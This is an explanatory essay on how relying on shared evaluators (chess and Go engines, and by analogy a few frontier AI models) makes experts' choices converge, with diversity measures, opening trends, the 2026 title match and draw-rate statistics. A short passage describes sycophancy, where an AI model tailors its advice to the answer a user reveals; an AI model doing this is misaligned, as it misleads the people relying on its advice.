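# When every expert consults the same superhuman evaluator: chess, Go and advice from a few AI models

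## What a shared evaluator is and how diversity is measured

Professional chess players spend much of their working time on preparation, the study of openings before a game. They now do most of it with engines, programs that play a board game and evaluate its positions far better than any human. Suppose two grandmasters will meet in a tournament next week. At home, each sets up the same position, a dozen moves into an opening they both play, and runs the same engine on it for ten minutes. In both cases the engine ranks the same move first and gives it nearly the same score. The two players will sit down at the board with the same move in mind and the same opinion of it, although they have not spoken to each other or copied anyone.

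An evaluator is any program or model that people consult to judge how good an option is. The option may be a chess move, a forecast or a policy, since many researchers, forecasters and officials now consult a handful of general AI models. When all members of a group consult the same evaluator, their choices tend to become more alike. This is called convergence, whether the choices get better or worse. Chess and Go have the longest history of this, because their professionals have used superhuman evaluators for years and left records of their games.

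### How an engine arrives at a score

An engine searches through possible continuations and uses an evaluation function to assign a number to each position it reaches. The FAQ of Stockfish, a free program that has been one of the strongest engines for years, explains the search using minimax, a simpler predecessor. White wants the highest number and Black wants the lowest. The program therefore tries each move and each reply, scores the resulting positions, and keeps the move that does best against the opponent's best reply. It then repeats this one half-move deeper.

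A complete search of this kind gets only 8 or perhaps 10 half-moves deep, even at millions of positions per second, because the starting position has 20 legal moves and later positions usually have more. Stockfish searches much deeper by skipping most of the tree. It cuts off unpromising branches, searches doubtful ones to a shallow depth and follows forcing moves such as checks further than the rest. At depth 50, version 15.1 considered on average about 1.5 moves per half-move. This gives 1.5 to the power of 50, or some 640 million positions, and Stockfish 18 can search over 500 million a second on the best hardware. Because it skips so much, Stockfish misses some short forced mates until it has searched to a great depth, and everyone who runs the same version with the same settings is exposed to the same gaps in its search.

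The evaluation function has changed more than the search. For years, experts wrote chess concepts into the function by hand and tuned them by testing. In August 2020, Stockfish added a neural network alongside the handmade function (*Introducing NNUE evaluation*). The network had learned from the evaluations of millions of positions and ran fast enough on an ordinary processor. All the leading engines now use neural networks to evaluate positions. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) gives a clearer idea of how much of an engine's judgment a network alone can hold. The researchers had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in the positions of 10 million human games and trained a network to predict the scores. Without search, the network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the chess site Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but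 only 2299 against other programs.

Engines score positions in pawns, or in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). A score of +1.00 used to mean an advantage worth about one extra pawn. The Stockfish developers have since rescaled their engine's scores so that +1.00 means a 50 per cent chance of winning against an equally strong engine in a fast game. At 0.00, the chances of winning and losing are equal, and both are tiny because nearly every such game ends in a draw.

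Other conversions are in use, and they are easy to misread. Ruoss and colleagues took theirs from Lichess:

win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

This gives 50 per cent for a level position and 59 per cent for +1.00. If two engines almost always draw from a level position, that 50 per cent cannot be the chance of winning. It makes more sense as an expected score in which a draw counts as half a point. Inferring a draw rate (the share of games that end without a winner) from engine scores requires distinguishing the chance of winning from the expected score.

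### How far engines exceed the best humans

Chess ratings use Elo points, and the gap between two ratings predicts the score of a match. In ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), the list for December 2026, Magnus Carlsen leads the world with 2804, and Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura are 12 points behind him. Engine ratings run a thousand points higher, though the exact figure means little because it depends on the opponents and conditions. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, both for games that begin from rearranged pieces. The Stockfish FAQ describes placing an engine on the human scale as almost impossible, because a human would have to take at least a few wins and draws from it.

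Handicap games make the gap easier to grasp. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reports a series of online blitz games in which Nakamura, then second in the world, began each game a knight ahead and lost 14–2. His opponent was a specially tuned version of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the ideas of Google DeepMind's AlphaZero. In March 2026 the project had the program play without its queen against opponents who gave up only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes more than 400 of these games against titled players, at three minutes each plus one second per move. The elite grandmaster Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, 20–14. Blitz favours the machine, and the organiser, Larry Kaufman, expects its results to drop noticeably with every minute added. Still, he says the machine's starting position is bad enough to resign, and several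 grandmasters could not get an even score against it.

### General AI models as advisers

An engine returns a move and a number, and neither depends on who is asking. A general AI model's answer, however, depends on how the question is worded. Two ministers who consult the same model about the same tax may get different advice because one of them revealed the answer he wanted. Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy. It could keep people's conclusions different even when they all use one model. It could also hide convergence if the model agrees with each person's opinion but gives everyone the same supporting arguments.

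A model's advice is also harder to check than a chess engine's. A player who doubts an engine can let it run longer, try a second engine or play the line out, and the game produces a result within hours. Someone who follows a model's advice on housing policy may wait years for a result and will never see what the alternative would have done. Mathematics and programming are more like chess, because a proof checker or a set of tests can settle many questions.

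The most capable general models at a given time are called frontier models, and in late 2026 the leading ones come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Having so few leading developers suggests that advice comes from few sources, but only usage figures could show how few.

### Three reasons why people agree

A record of people's choices does not show why they chose alike. Sometimes they agree because the answer is right. For chess positions with few pieces left, tablebases (databases of exact results) show whether a position is won, and two players who both look up the only winning move lose nothing by agreeing.

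People can also agree on a mistake. In April 2025 Stockfish, playing White against Leela, evaluated a position as an almost certain win. Leela then gave up its queen to set up a fortress, a formation that the stronger side's pieces cannot enter, and the game was drawn after 132 moves. The Spectator points out that humans can readily see why White makes no progress there. But two grandmasters who had reached that position in their analysis and trusted Stockfish would both have aimed for it, and each would have seemed to confirm the other's judgment. Corrections spread in the same way. Stockfish's developers report that version 18 evaluates fortresses significantly better than earlier versions, and everyone who updates gets the same improvement.

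People can also share mistakes without consulting the same machine. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) recalls that professional commentators, who had all learned from the same human tradition, at first thought AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was an error, but it turned out to be decisive.

Fashion is the remaining cause. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, reports that the celebrated player Go Seigen criticised a particular eighth move in 1996. The move had been gaining popularity and had a respectable win rate, but it vanished from professional play shortly afterwards. Go Seigen may well have been right, which makes the effect of fashion hard to isolate. Beheim also cites evidence that Go players pick moves because they are popular, even after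 accounting for the moves' performance and the players' own past preferences.

Players still follow fashion when they use engines. If an engine scores four opening moves almost equally, within a few hundredths of a pawn, and everybody plays the same one, the scores cannot explain the choice. Telling a right answer from a shared mistake requires a check from outside the group, such as a solved position, an actual result or a judge who learned elsewhere.

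A judge of that last sort can be harder to find than the number of available programs suggests. The network in Stockfish 19, the current version, learned from hundreds of billions of positions that a Leela network had rescored. A player who checks Stockfish against Leela is consulting two programs whose evaluations partly share a source, although they search differently. The worry is correlated errors, which are mistakes that different judges tend to make on the same cases and in the same direction. Monoculture means many decision makers relying on one evaluator, or on several that err alike. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reserve the term for the extreme case, in which a single algorithm makes all the decisions in a domain.

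### Measuring diversity

Measures of diversity describe how alike the choices are and leave the cause open. Take all the games of some period and let p₁, p₂ and so on stand for the share of games that began with each opening. Four quantities are in common use:

- Richness counts the openings that occur at all, however rarely.
- Shannon diversity is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), the exponential of the entropy of the shares.
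- The concentration index, or HHI (for Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a name from the economics of market power), is Σ pᵢ², the sum of the squared shares. It equals the chance that two games drawn at random, with replacement, have the same opening, so a higher value means less diversity.
- The effective number is the number of equally common openings that would give the diversity observed. One version is 1/HHI, and Shannon diversity is another.

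Three of these measures are Hill numbers, a family Beheim borrows from ecology and defined by (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)). Setting q to 0 gives richness, and 2 gives 1/HHI. The formula is undefined at q = 1, but its value approaches Shannon diversity as q approaches 1. Rare openings count less as q increases.

Suppose players use ten openings equally, each in 10 per cent of games. The HHI is ten times 0.01, or 0.10, and every version of the effective number is 10. Now suppose one opening rises to 60 per cent and the other nine split the remaining 40 evenly. The favourite contributes 0.36 to the HHI and the other nine together add about 0.018, for a total of 0.378. The effective number based on the HHI drops to 2.6, although all ten openings are still in use.

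| Use of openings | Richness | Shannon diversity | HHI | Effective number (1/HHI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 10% each | 10 | 10.0 | 0.100 | 10.0 |
| One at 60%, nine sharing 40% | 10 | 4.7 | 0.378 | 2.6 |
| One at 65%, nine sharing 30%, five new ones at 1% each | 15 | 4.6 | 0.433 | 2.3 |

The last row adds novelties, which are choices that earlier records do not contain. Five new openings have raised richness by half, but the favourite's share has also risen by another five points, and both versions of the effective number have fallen. The period can correctly be called creative, because players introduced new ideas, and also narrow, because a player is likely to face less variety on a given day.

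Real distributions can be more lopsided than this. Beheim examined 118,348 Go games from 1600 to 2024 and treated the first two moves as the opening. Players used 256 of the 16,902 possible pairs of moves. The eight most common pairs covered 90 per cent of the games, and the Shannon diversity was 11.1.

Such figures depend on the analyst's choices. Richness grows with the number of games collected, so a well-documented decade will look more varied than a poorly documented one. To guard against this when comparing periods, Beheim repeatedly draws 100 games at random from each and averages the results. The number of moves counted also matters. Two chess games that share their first five moves may differ by the tenth, but a count that stops at move five records them as identical.

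Pooling everybody's games also hides who played what. The effective number of openings is 10 when ten players each stick to a different opening, and it is also 10 when each player rotates equally through all ten. But a player's opening repertoire, the set of lines they are ready to play, contains one opening in the first group and ten in the second, so an opponent has far more to prepare for in the second.

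## How engine preparation changed the openings of tournament chess

To prepare for a single game, a player first searches a database of several million games for those the opponent has played with the colour they will have. The results form a tree of moves that shows how often each move was played and how those games ended. Suppose the opponent answers 1.e4, the two-square advance of White's king's pawn, with 1...c5, the Sicilian Defence, in eight games out of ten. (The dots mark a move by Black.) The player follows the tree to a position that the opponent reaches often and in which White still has several reasonable moves.

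The player then has the engine list the best four or five moves with their scores, chooses one, and works through the replies that the opponent is likely to consider. The player finds an answer to each reply and continues along each branch until it reaches a forced draw, a clear advantage or a position that the player would be happy to handle alone. The player saves the analysis, memorizes it and reviews it before the game. Leading players often have teams to do much of this. Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman (2023), in *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess*, date the wide availability of engines among the elite to the late 1990s. Finding the best reply in a position used to take hours or days and now takes seconds.

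This routine tends to eliminate moves that are slightly worse than the best. Suppose a move loses a third of a pawn, but only if Black finds one awkward reply. A grandmaster facing it for the first time during a game may well miss the reply, so before engines such a move could earn points for years. Today the next opponent finds the reply at home with an engine in a minute. A player who keeps using the move starts each game slightly worse off and gets nothing in return, so the move drops out of serious play. Moves within a few hundredths of a pawn of the best are more likely to stay in use, because their engine scores give players no reason to abandon them.

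### Three openings with a changed reputation

The Berlin Defence begins 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 Nf6. In its best-known line, the players exchange queens on move eight, and Black loses the right to castle and has doubled pawns. But Black keeps both bishops, and without queens White has little to attack the king with. According to Lappo and colleagues, the opening became popular after Vladimir Kramnik used it to win the world championship in 2000.

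The Lichess post *How have White's Responses to the Najdorf Changed over the Years?* counts classical games (those at slow time limits) between players rated above 2400, plus games from before ratings existed. Until the 1910s Black answered 1.e4 with 1...e5 about 80 per cent of the time. The Sicilian overtook that reply in the mid-twentieth century, but 1...e5 has gained ground again since 2000. The post suggests that this may be because the Berlin and the Petroff Defence (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nf6) became established as very solid.

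The dates only partly support the common view that engines explain the Berlin's success. A human champion made the opening respectable in 2000, when the programs a player could run at home were not yet superhuman and had a reputation for overrating White's chances in the Berlin endgame. Engines can explain how it stayed respectable, because White's analysts have had a quarter of a century and increasingly strong programs and still haven't found a convincing advantage. Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 1* (2026) reports that when the Berlin appeared in the first game of the world championship match in November 2026, the defending champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, called it "just a very common opening".

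The evidence that engines changed play is stronger in the Caro–Kann Defence (1.e4 c6 2.d4 d5). White can exchange pawns with 3.exd5 or push past with 3.e5. Lappo and colleagues found that the exchange had become steadily rarer, and they cite engine analysis in which 3.e5 gives White the best winning chances while the exchange lets Black equalise. But the exchange had also been scoring badly, so players could have learned to avoid it from the results alone.

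Engines seem to have added an option for White in the Najdorf, a branch of the Sicilian that Black enters with 5...a6. The move 6.h3, which advances an edge pawn one square, was long rare. During the 2010s, strong engines made such quiet edge-pawn moves fashionable in many positions, and 6.h3 spread quickly.

### Did the choice of openings become narrower?

If weak lines drop out and everybody consults similar programs, repertoires ought to shrink. The best evidence on how opening moves spread comes from Lappo and colleagues, who collected 3.45 million games from 1971 to 2019, all between players rated 2000 or higher. They began with a model in which players simply copy: next year's choices in a position are random draws from this year's games, so each move keeps its share on average. They then gave each move a fitness f, which says how much faster or slower it spreads than copying would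 predict. With p for a move's share this year, its expected share next year is

fᵢpᵢ / Σ fⱼpⱼ

If a move has a share of 30 per cent and a fitness of 1.2, and all other moves in the position have a fitness of 1, its share should rise to 0.36/1.06, or 34 per cent. The researchers let a move's fitness depend on how common it already was, its results among all players, and its results and popularity among the year's top 50 players. They fitted the model to data from 1980 to 2019 for three positions.

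Many moves spread more readily when they were rare. After 1.d4, the reply 1...d5 became more common until about 2005 and then declined, while 1...Nf6 did the opposite. Neither win rates nor the habits of the top 50 appeared to matter for these replies. The preference for rarer moves was weak, at most 1.9 percentage points a year for 1...d5, but such a preference protects variety because it slows a popular move's spread before it crowds out the rest. Players' use of the Caro–Kann exchange responded to its poor results as well as its rarity. The Najdorf's 6.h3 gained popularity however common it already was, and its success among the top 50 seems to have led other players to adopt it.

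Lappo and colleagues suggest that engines explain the preference for rare moves, since opponents prepare most deeply for popular lines. They contrast this with Go, where researchers measured a preference for popular moves when Go programs were still weak. The explanation is plausible, but the model cannot confirm it. Because the model fits a single set of coefficients to all forty years, it does not show whether the preference grew once engines arrived. It also cannot distinguish a player who simply copies a grandmaster's 6.h3 from one who sees the move in the grandmaster's game, checks it with an engine and adopts it because of the engine's evaluation.

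The same work gives some evidence that opening choices narrowed at the very top. In the world championship matches of 2016, 2018 and 2021, Black answered 1.d4 with 1...Nf6 in all but one game. However, Magnus Carlsen played in all three matches, so this partly reflects his and his opponents' preferences. The games could also still develop in many different ways after that single move.

Individual players narrow their choice of openings with experience. Chowdhary, Iacopini and Battiston (2023), in *Quantifying human performance in chess*, analysed 123 million online games by almost a million players on Lichess. For each player with at least 3,000 games, they split the career into three stages of a thousand games and measured the entropy of the player's openings in each stage. This entropy fell, both for the first move and for the opening as a whole. Experts also chose from fewer main openings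 than beginners, but they met a greater variety of continuations within those openings and switched openings between games more often.

Chowdhary and colleagues compared players' early games with their later ones, and people specialise in most skills as they learn what suits them, so the specialisation they found should not be attributed to engines. Online opponents also come at random from a huge pool, so hardly anybody prepares for a particular person, and being predictable hurts a player with one favourite opening less than it would hurt a grandmaster. A group of specialists can also stay diverse if its members specialise in different openings.

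The Lichess post on the Najdorf examines play closer to the elite level. White has an unusually wide choice on move six. In the 1960s 6.Bg5 was by far the most common move, and 6.Be3 came into fashion over the following two decades. In recent years all the bigger lines have lost ground to less familiar ones. 6.Rg1 rose quickly in popularity around 2020, 6.Bd3 is more popular than ever, and 6.f4 has recovered from a decline that began in the 1990s, though it still looks obsolete in the data of Lappo and colleagues, which end in 2019. Yet the Najdorf itself seems to be growing at the expense of the other open Sicilians, the lines in which White plays an early d4. The change in variety therefore depends on whether one counts named openings, where it seems to have fallen, or sixth moves in the Najdorf, where it has risen.

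A direct test would take the top hundred players of each year, draw the same number of games from each year, and compute the effective number of openings at several depths, such as five, ten and fifteen moves. The two academic studies and the Lichess post don't do this. They show that experienced players specialised and that rare moves gained share from common ones, but not whether engines reduced the overall variety of elite openings.

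### When the second-best move scores better

An engine's score assumes that the opponent replies well. People do so mostly in lines they have prepared, and they cannot memorise everything. Suppose White chooses between the main line, which the engine ranks first, and a slightly worse sideline. Black has time to prepare for only one of them and must decide which before the game. The entries are invented values for White's expected score.

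| | Black prepared the main line | Black prepared the sideline |
|---|---|---|
| White plays the main line | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| White plays the sideline | 0.58 | 0.46 |

Against a prepared opponent, White scores 0.04 more with the main line than with the sideline, in keeping with the engine's ranking. Black scores 0.12 less when unprepared for either line. If White always plays the main line, Black always prepares for it and White scores 0.50. White could then score 0.58 by switching to the sideline, but if White always plays it, opponents will soon prepare for it and White will score 0.46. In the only stable solution, White chooses unpredictably, playing each line half the time, and Black prepares for the main line two-thirds of the time. White then scores 0.54 on average with either line.

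More sidelines mean more variety. If White has five sidelines of the same quality and Black can still prepare for only one line, White does best by playing the main line and each sideline equally often. The effective number of openings rises from 2 to 6, and White's expected score rises to about 0.57. In this example, the players' choices spread out because everyone trusts the same engine and agrees on which move is best.

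Either of two changes to the numbers reverses the result. If the sideline is 0.15 worse than the main line instead of 0.04, it scores only 0.47 even when it catches Black unprepared, and White should never play it. A sideline is worth playing only if White gains more from surprise than he loses by choosing the weaker line. And if Black can prepare for every line, White gains nothing from surprise, and everyone returns to the main line. Engines help Black find an answer to any sideline quickly, but they also help White search through dozens of sidelines for those almost as good as the main line. The limits of human memory probably favour variety, since a player can analyse far more lines with an engine than anyone can remember at the board.

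Surprise openings were valuable before engines. Shahade (2026), in *The Masterpiece and the Mistake*, recalls the 1995 title match, in which Garry Kasparov, normally a Najdorf player, suddenly adopted the Dragon, another branch of the Sicilian, against Viswanathan Anand. He took the lead with it and soon used it to win a second, shorter game. Engines have since made it easier for players to reject bad surprises while preparing at home.

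### The 2026 world championship match

Gukesh of India is defending his world title against Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan in a 14-game match in Geneva. According to ChessBase's *World Championship Game 10* (2026), Sindarov leads 6–4 after ten games, with two wins and eight draws. Those games included at least eight different openings. Players have more reason to vary their openings in a title match than in an ordinary tournament, because each side can spend months studying one opponent.

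The match began with four draws. In game 1, a Berlin Defence, Sindarov showed his preparation with a check on move nine and chose the second most common continuation on move 12. Gukesh answered on move 13 with a bishop move that looked somewhat illogical. Sindarov said afterwards that he had known the move, but he still needed 23 minutes to reply. In game 2, Gukesh chose the London System, a quiet opening for White. Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 2* (2026) found fewer than 20 earlier master games with the position before White's eighth move. Despite the rare position, both players played safely and drew by repetition on move 20.

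Game 4 had the most discussed novelty. IANS's *World Chess Championship* (2026) reports that Sindarov's choice of the Petroff surprised many experts because he had seldom played it. Gukesh replied with a very rare bishop move on move five, and Sindarov thought for 18 minutes. Four moves later Gukesh moved his queen to b1, which IANS describes as previously unplayed. The move let Black damage White's pawns, but it also set a trap. If Black castled, as most players would by instinct, White could regain the initiative with a knight capture on d5. Sindarov saw the trap, and the game ended in a draw. ChessBase's *World Championship Game 4* (2026) notes that neither player had made a major mistake in the match up to then.

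Gukesh said afterwards that the queen move "would be dubious without preparation", though Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 4* (2026) notes that his use of time suggested he had already left his specific preparation and was applying an idea similar to one from the previous game. Even so, his remark is a reason to doubt that such moves show independence from engines. A player who picks the engine's fifth choice has usually checked with the engine that it is playable, so the moves become more varied but still rely on the same source of judgment. If the engine misjudges some type of position, it will misjudge it in the sidelines as well as in the main line.

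Sindarov won the next two games. In game 5 he used the King's Indian Attack, a flexible set-up for White, but Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 5* (2026) traces the win to a queen move by Gukesh on move 31, long after the opening. Game 6 better shows the value of surprise. Leading by a point, Sindarov could have returned to the solid Petroff, but he played the Hyperaccelerated Dragon, a Sicilian line that some consider inferior at this level and that had last appeared in a title match almost 70 years earlier. Gukesh answered with a rare seventh move and later spent almost 24 minutes on one decision. Sindarov gave up a rook for a minor piece on move 13, and Gukesh, short of time, blundered on move 23 and resigned two moves later.

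The opening did not win that game by itself. According to Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 6* (2026), a miscalculation by Sindarov on move 16 let Gukesh equalise, and the players could have repeated moves for a draw soon afterwards. Gukesh used extra time on unfamiliar positions, and being short of time made the later mistakes more likely. An engine score of the opening position does not account for such miscalculations or time pressure.

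Two points behind, Gukesh began choosing openings for their winning chances. In game 7 he played the French Defence. Sindarov chose the quiet exchange variation, and Gukesh responded with a rare, asymmetrical set-up that left Sindarov with ten moves to make in ten minutes, according to Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 7* (2026). In game 8, an English Opening, Gukesh played a small surprise on move two, which Sindarov copied, according to Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 8* (2026). In game 9 Gukesh played the Modern Defence, which concedes the centre to White at first in return for a complicated fight. Both players got into severe time trouble, and Sindarov blundered away a winning chance, according to Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 9* (2026). All three games ended in draws.

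In game 10, another Petroff, played on 6 December, both players had tried to escape the other's preparation by move nine. Gukesh's eighth move was a queen move that had never appeared in a master-level game. Sindarov answered his next move with 9...Rb8, a quiet rook move that Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 10* (2026) classes as a way to avoid the opponent's preparation. Gukesh then thought for more than twenty minutes. He later built his largest advantage of the match, but missed the only move that would have kept it, and the game was drawn.

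## Why draws became more common in tournament chess

Only five of the 20 games in the first official world championship match, in 1886, ended in draws. A decade later, Emanuel Lasker and Wilhelm Steinitz drew five of the 17 games in their title match. By contrast, more than three quarters of the games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches ended in draws, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022). In 2018 he and Fabiano Caruana drew all twelve of their games at slow time limits, which had never happened before in a title match, and they played rapid games to decide the winner.

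The share of draws has varied since then. Qi (2026), in *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess*, counts five decisive games out of 14 in the 2024 match, so the other nine were draws. ChessBase reports that Gukesh and Sindarov drew eight of the first ten games in their current match.

Tournaments give a steadier draw rate because more people play in them. At the Sinquefield Cup in August 2026, ten players with an average rating of about 2750 drew 29 of their 45 classical games, or 64 per cent, according to the crosstable in Grand Chess Tour's *2026 Sinquefield Cup* (2026). Lichess' *Predicting the Outcome of Chess Games* reports similar shares for classical games of the last ten years. Players rated 2600 drew about 60 per cent of their games against each other, and players rated 2750 drew 67 per cent. The share falls when opponents are less evenly matched. A 2600 player with White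 draws about 45 per cent of games against 2500 players.

Who is invited to a tournament also affects its draw rate. McShane (2026) concedes in *Top draw* that a few elite events become dull strings of draws, but notes that most top players also play ordinary grandmasters in leagues and open tournaments.

It is unclear whether draws between elite players have become more common since players began to use engines. Woman Grandmaster Qiyu Zhou analysed 78,468 games for ChessBase, all played from 1971 to 2017 between players rated above 2600. The yearly share of draws was mostly around 60 to 70 per cent until the mid-1980s and stayed a little above 50 per cent from the early 1990s. These figures are weak evidence of a decline because the later years include many rapid and blitz games, which are drawn less often, and some of the early years have fewer than 200 games.

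*Is Classical Chess Dead From Draws?* (SmarterChess, 2018) examined 2,096 classical games between players rated 2750 or higher and found that draws became more common from 2008 to 2018, even after adjusting for the ratings. The trend is less certain than the statistical test suggests, because the test treats every game as independent when a small group of players played each other repeatedly.

### Draws below the elite

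The rise in draws began long before chess engines and ended before any player had a strong one at home. *A data-driven exploration of the evolution of chess* (Olson, 2014) examined more than 650,000 recorded tournament games. The share of games drawn rose from one in ten in 1850 to one in three in 2013, though it had dipped slightly since 1980. Part of the rise may come from the records, since people in the nineteenth century were more likely to preserve a brilliant win than a quiet draw.

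The best evidence for a more recent rise comes from *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, by the economists Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026). They collected 3.9 million classical games played from March 2015 to November 2023 between players rated at least 1500. Half of the ratings lay between roughly 1750 and 2150, so these are mostly club players and amateurs. The economists compared the five years before the Covid break with the period from September 2021, leaving out the 18 months in between, when few tournaments took place and the mix of players was unusual.

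The share of draws rose from 23.6 to 27.7 per cent. White and Black both won less often, and Black's share of wins fell slightly more. Draws increased at every rating level the researchers examined. The share rose from about 27 to 29 per cent in games between players rated 1700, from 30 to 35 per cent between players rated 2000, and from 40 to 45 per cent between players rated 2300.

A change in who was playing could produce such a rise, so Ben-Moshe and Genesove also looked at pairs of players who had met in both periods with the same colours. These pairs drew 29.7 per cent of their games before the break and 34.4 per cent after it. After adjusting for changes in the players' ratings, the rise is about four percentage points, the same as in the full sample.

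The researchers then expressed the change in rating points. For the earlier period, they estimated how the chance of a draw depended on the two players' average rating and on the gap between them. They looked for the straight-line conversion of ratings that would make the later results match the earlier pattern most closely, and arrived at

earlier equivalent = 559.9 + 0.792 × later rating

A player rated 2000 after the break drew as often as a player rated 2144 before it. Likewise, a rating of 1700 corresponds to an earlier 1906, and 2300 to 2382. Converting ratings this way removes 94 per cent of the mismatch in draws, measured in squared differences. It works about as well for White's wins and Black's wins, but those results are only partly independent evidence, because the chances of a draw, a White win and a Black win must add up to 100 per cent.

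Lower-rated players seem to have improved most, by 206 points at 1700 compared with 144 at 2000. This result needs some care because the draw rate among weaker players hardly depends on rating. Before the break, a difference of about 200 points raised it only from 27 to 29 per cent. Even a small increase in draws, whatever its cause, therefore produces a large estimated rating gain at that level.

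### Why ratings hardly moved

If players became so much stronger, one might expect their ratings to rise. The median rating in the sample instead slipped from 1951 to 1928. The reason lies in the formula that updates a rating R after each game:

new R = R + K(S − q), with q = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

S is the result (1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss), D is the player's rating minus the opponent's, and K sets the size of the adjustment. The formula compares the result with q, the score that the rating gap predicts, and does not measure how well either player played.

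Suppose two players rated 2000 each used to win 35 per cent of their games against each other and draw the other 30 per cent. Each averaged 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.5, which is the expected score for equally rated players if we ignore the advantage of the first move. Both then improve, so that each wins 32.5 per cent and they draw 35 per cent. Each still averages 0.325 + 0.175 = 0.5, so neither gains rating points on average. If only one had improved, that player would have scored more than half and taken rating points from the other.

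An improvement that all players share therefore doesn't show up in their ratings. It affects chess results only because chess games can end in draws. Go games hardly ever do, so the same improvement could leave Go results unchanged.

The ratings suggest that the improvement was widespread. If only a few players had improved, they would have climbed past the others. Ben-Moshe and Genesove compared players' ranks three years apart and found no more reshuffling across the Covid break than in the years before it.

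Favourites did score slightly less than before. For two players with an average rating of 2000 and a gap of 200 points, the stronger player's expected score fell from about 0.70 to 0.67. This drop equals roughly 30 rating points, far less than the 144 in the conversion. Among pairs who had met in both periods, the change was close to zero.

### Were engines responsible?

Ben-Moshe and Genesove propose Stockfish 12 as a possible cause of the increase in draws. This free chess engine, released in September 2020, was the first version of Stockfish to include a neural network, and it was about 130 rating points stronger than its predecessor. The big chess sites adopted it within months. The draw rate was higher in 36 of the 38 months from October 2020 than in any earlier month.

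Engines had been far stronger than humans for years by then, but the researchers argue that players still doubted them in closed or strategic positions, and that the new version, which was 130 points stronger, almost removed those doubts. Players could then spend their time understanding the recommended move instead of questioning it. This is plausible, but the data contain only results and ratings. They do not show which moves or openings people played, how they prepared or whether they used an engine.

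The release also fell in the middle of the Covid break, and Ben-Moshe and Genesove consider four other explanations:

- Players may have returned rusty or cautious. The effect should then have faded, but draws kept increasing by about 0.7 points a year until the data end.
- Rules or prizes may have changed. The researchers found no change in the draw rules that fits the timing. Some elite events adopted formats that discourage draws, which would have worked in the opposite direction.
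- Different people may have come back. The comparison of the same pairs speaks against this, although players who returned and met again are themselves a selected group.
- Habits may have changed for other reasons. Months of online play could have altered how people prepare, which openings they choose or how readily they take risks. The researchers cannot rule this out.

Part of the rise may have continued an earlier trend. Before the break, the draw rate at given ratings was increasing by about 0.2 percentage points a year. The midpoints of the two periods are about five years apart, so the same trend would account for one of the four points. Among the pairs with the same colours, the earlier increase was about 0.4 points a year, enough to account for two of the four points. The jump in the full sample is too sudden for a trend alone to explain, but the trend leaves less than the full four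 points for engines to explain.

Ratings can also become inaccurate when few rated games take place. A teenager who improved during the lockdown would have returned with an outdated rating and drawn with higher-rated opponents. In March 2024 the International Chess Federation, FIDE, raised only ratings below 2000, adding 120 points at 1700, because it was concerned that they had become too low for the players' strength. Ben-Moshe and Genesove note that this adjustment is similar in direction to their conversion. Their results are good evidence that players with a given rating now play better than before, but much weaker evidence that Stockfish 12 caused the change.

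### Fewer mistakes or more similar choices

Engines can lead to more draws by helping players make fewer losing mistakes. Engines can also make players' choices more alike, so that both opponents follow the same analysis into a position they know is level. Only the second effect involves convergence, and a higher draw rate alone could result from either or both.

A simple model shows how much skill can do without any convergence. Assume that a game without serious mistakes ends in a draw. Steinitz already held this view, and wrote that all experts conceded it. Let e be the chance that a player makes a losing error at some point in the game, and let the two players err independently. The game is a draw if neither does:

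chance of a draw = (1 − e)²

| Games | Share of draws | Value of e that gives this share |
|---|---|---|
| World championship match of 1886 | 25% | 0.50 |
| Ordinary tournaments before the Covid break | 23.6% | 0.51 |
| Ordinary tournaments after the Covid break | 27.7% | 0.47 |
| Sinquefield Cup 2026 | 64% | 0.20 |
| Games between top engines | 95% | 0.03 |

The figure for engines comes from Qi. In correspondence chess, where players may consult engines during the game, almost every game also ends in a draw.

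A fall in the error chance e from 0.51 to 0.47 would be enough to produce the entire rise in draws after 2020, even if every player kept their old openings. The same improvement adds more draws among stronger players, because their e is already lower. Cutting e by one percentage point adds about one point to the draw rate when e is near 0.5, and 1.6 points when it is near 0.2.

The model is crude because it counts a game in which both players err as decisive, although the second error often cancels the first. The value of e depends on the difficulty of the positions as well as on skill, so the table does not show that Steinitz played like a modern club player.

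Two players who memorise the same engine-checked moves can draw more often without getting any better at finding moves. Suppose that every move a player has to find alone carries a 1 per cent risk of a losing error. If both must find 40 moves, the chance that neither errs and the game is drawn is 0.99 to the power of 80, or 45 per cent. If both have memorised the same 20 moves, each has only 20 left to find, and the chance of a draw rises to 67 per cent. The example exaggerates the effect, because losing errors are rarer in the opening than later on. The effect also depends on both players following the same line, because if one leaves it early, both have to find their own moves from then on.

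TechSpot's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules* describes masters who often play their first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following lines that both players know are equal.

However, similar choices do not have to lead to draws. Suppose e is 0.1 in a quiet opening and 0.4 in a sharp one, so that 81 per cent of games with the quiet opening and 36 per cent of games with the sharp one are drawn. If players use each in half of their games, about 59 per cent of all games are drawn. That share rises if everyone settles on the quiet opening and falls if everyone settles on the sharp one, even though opening choices become equally uniform in both cases.

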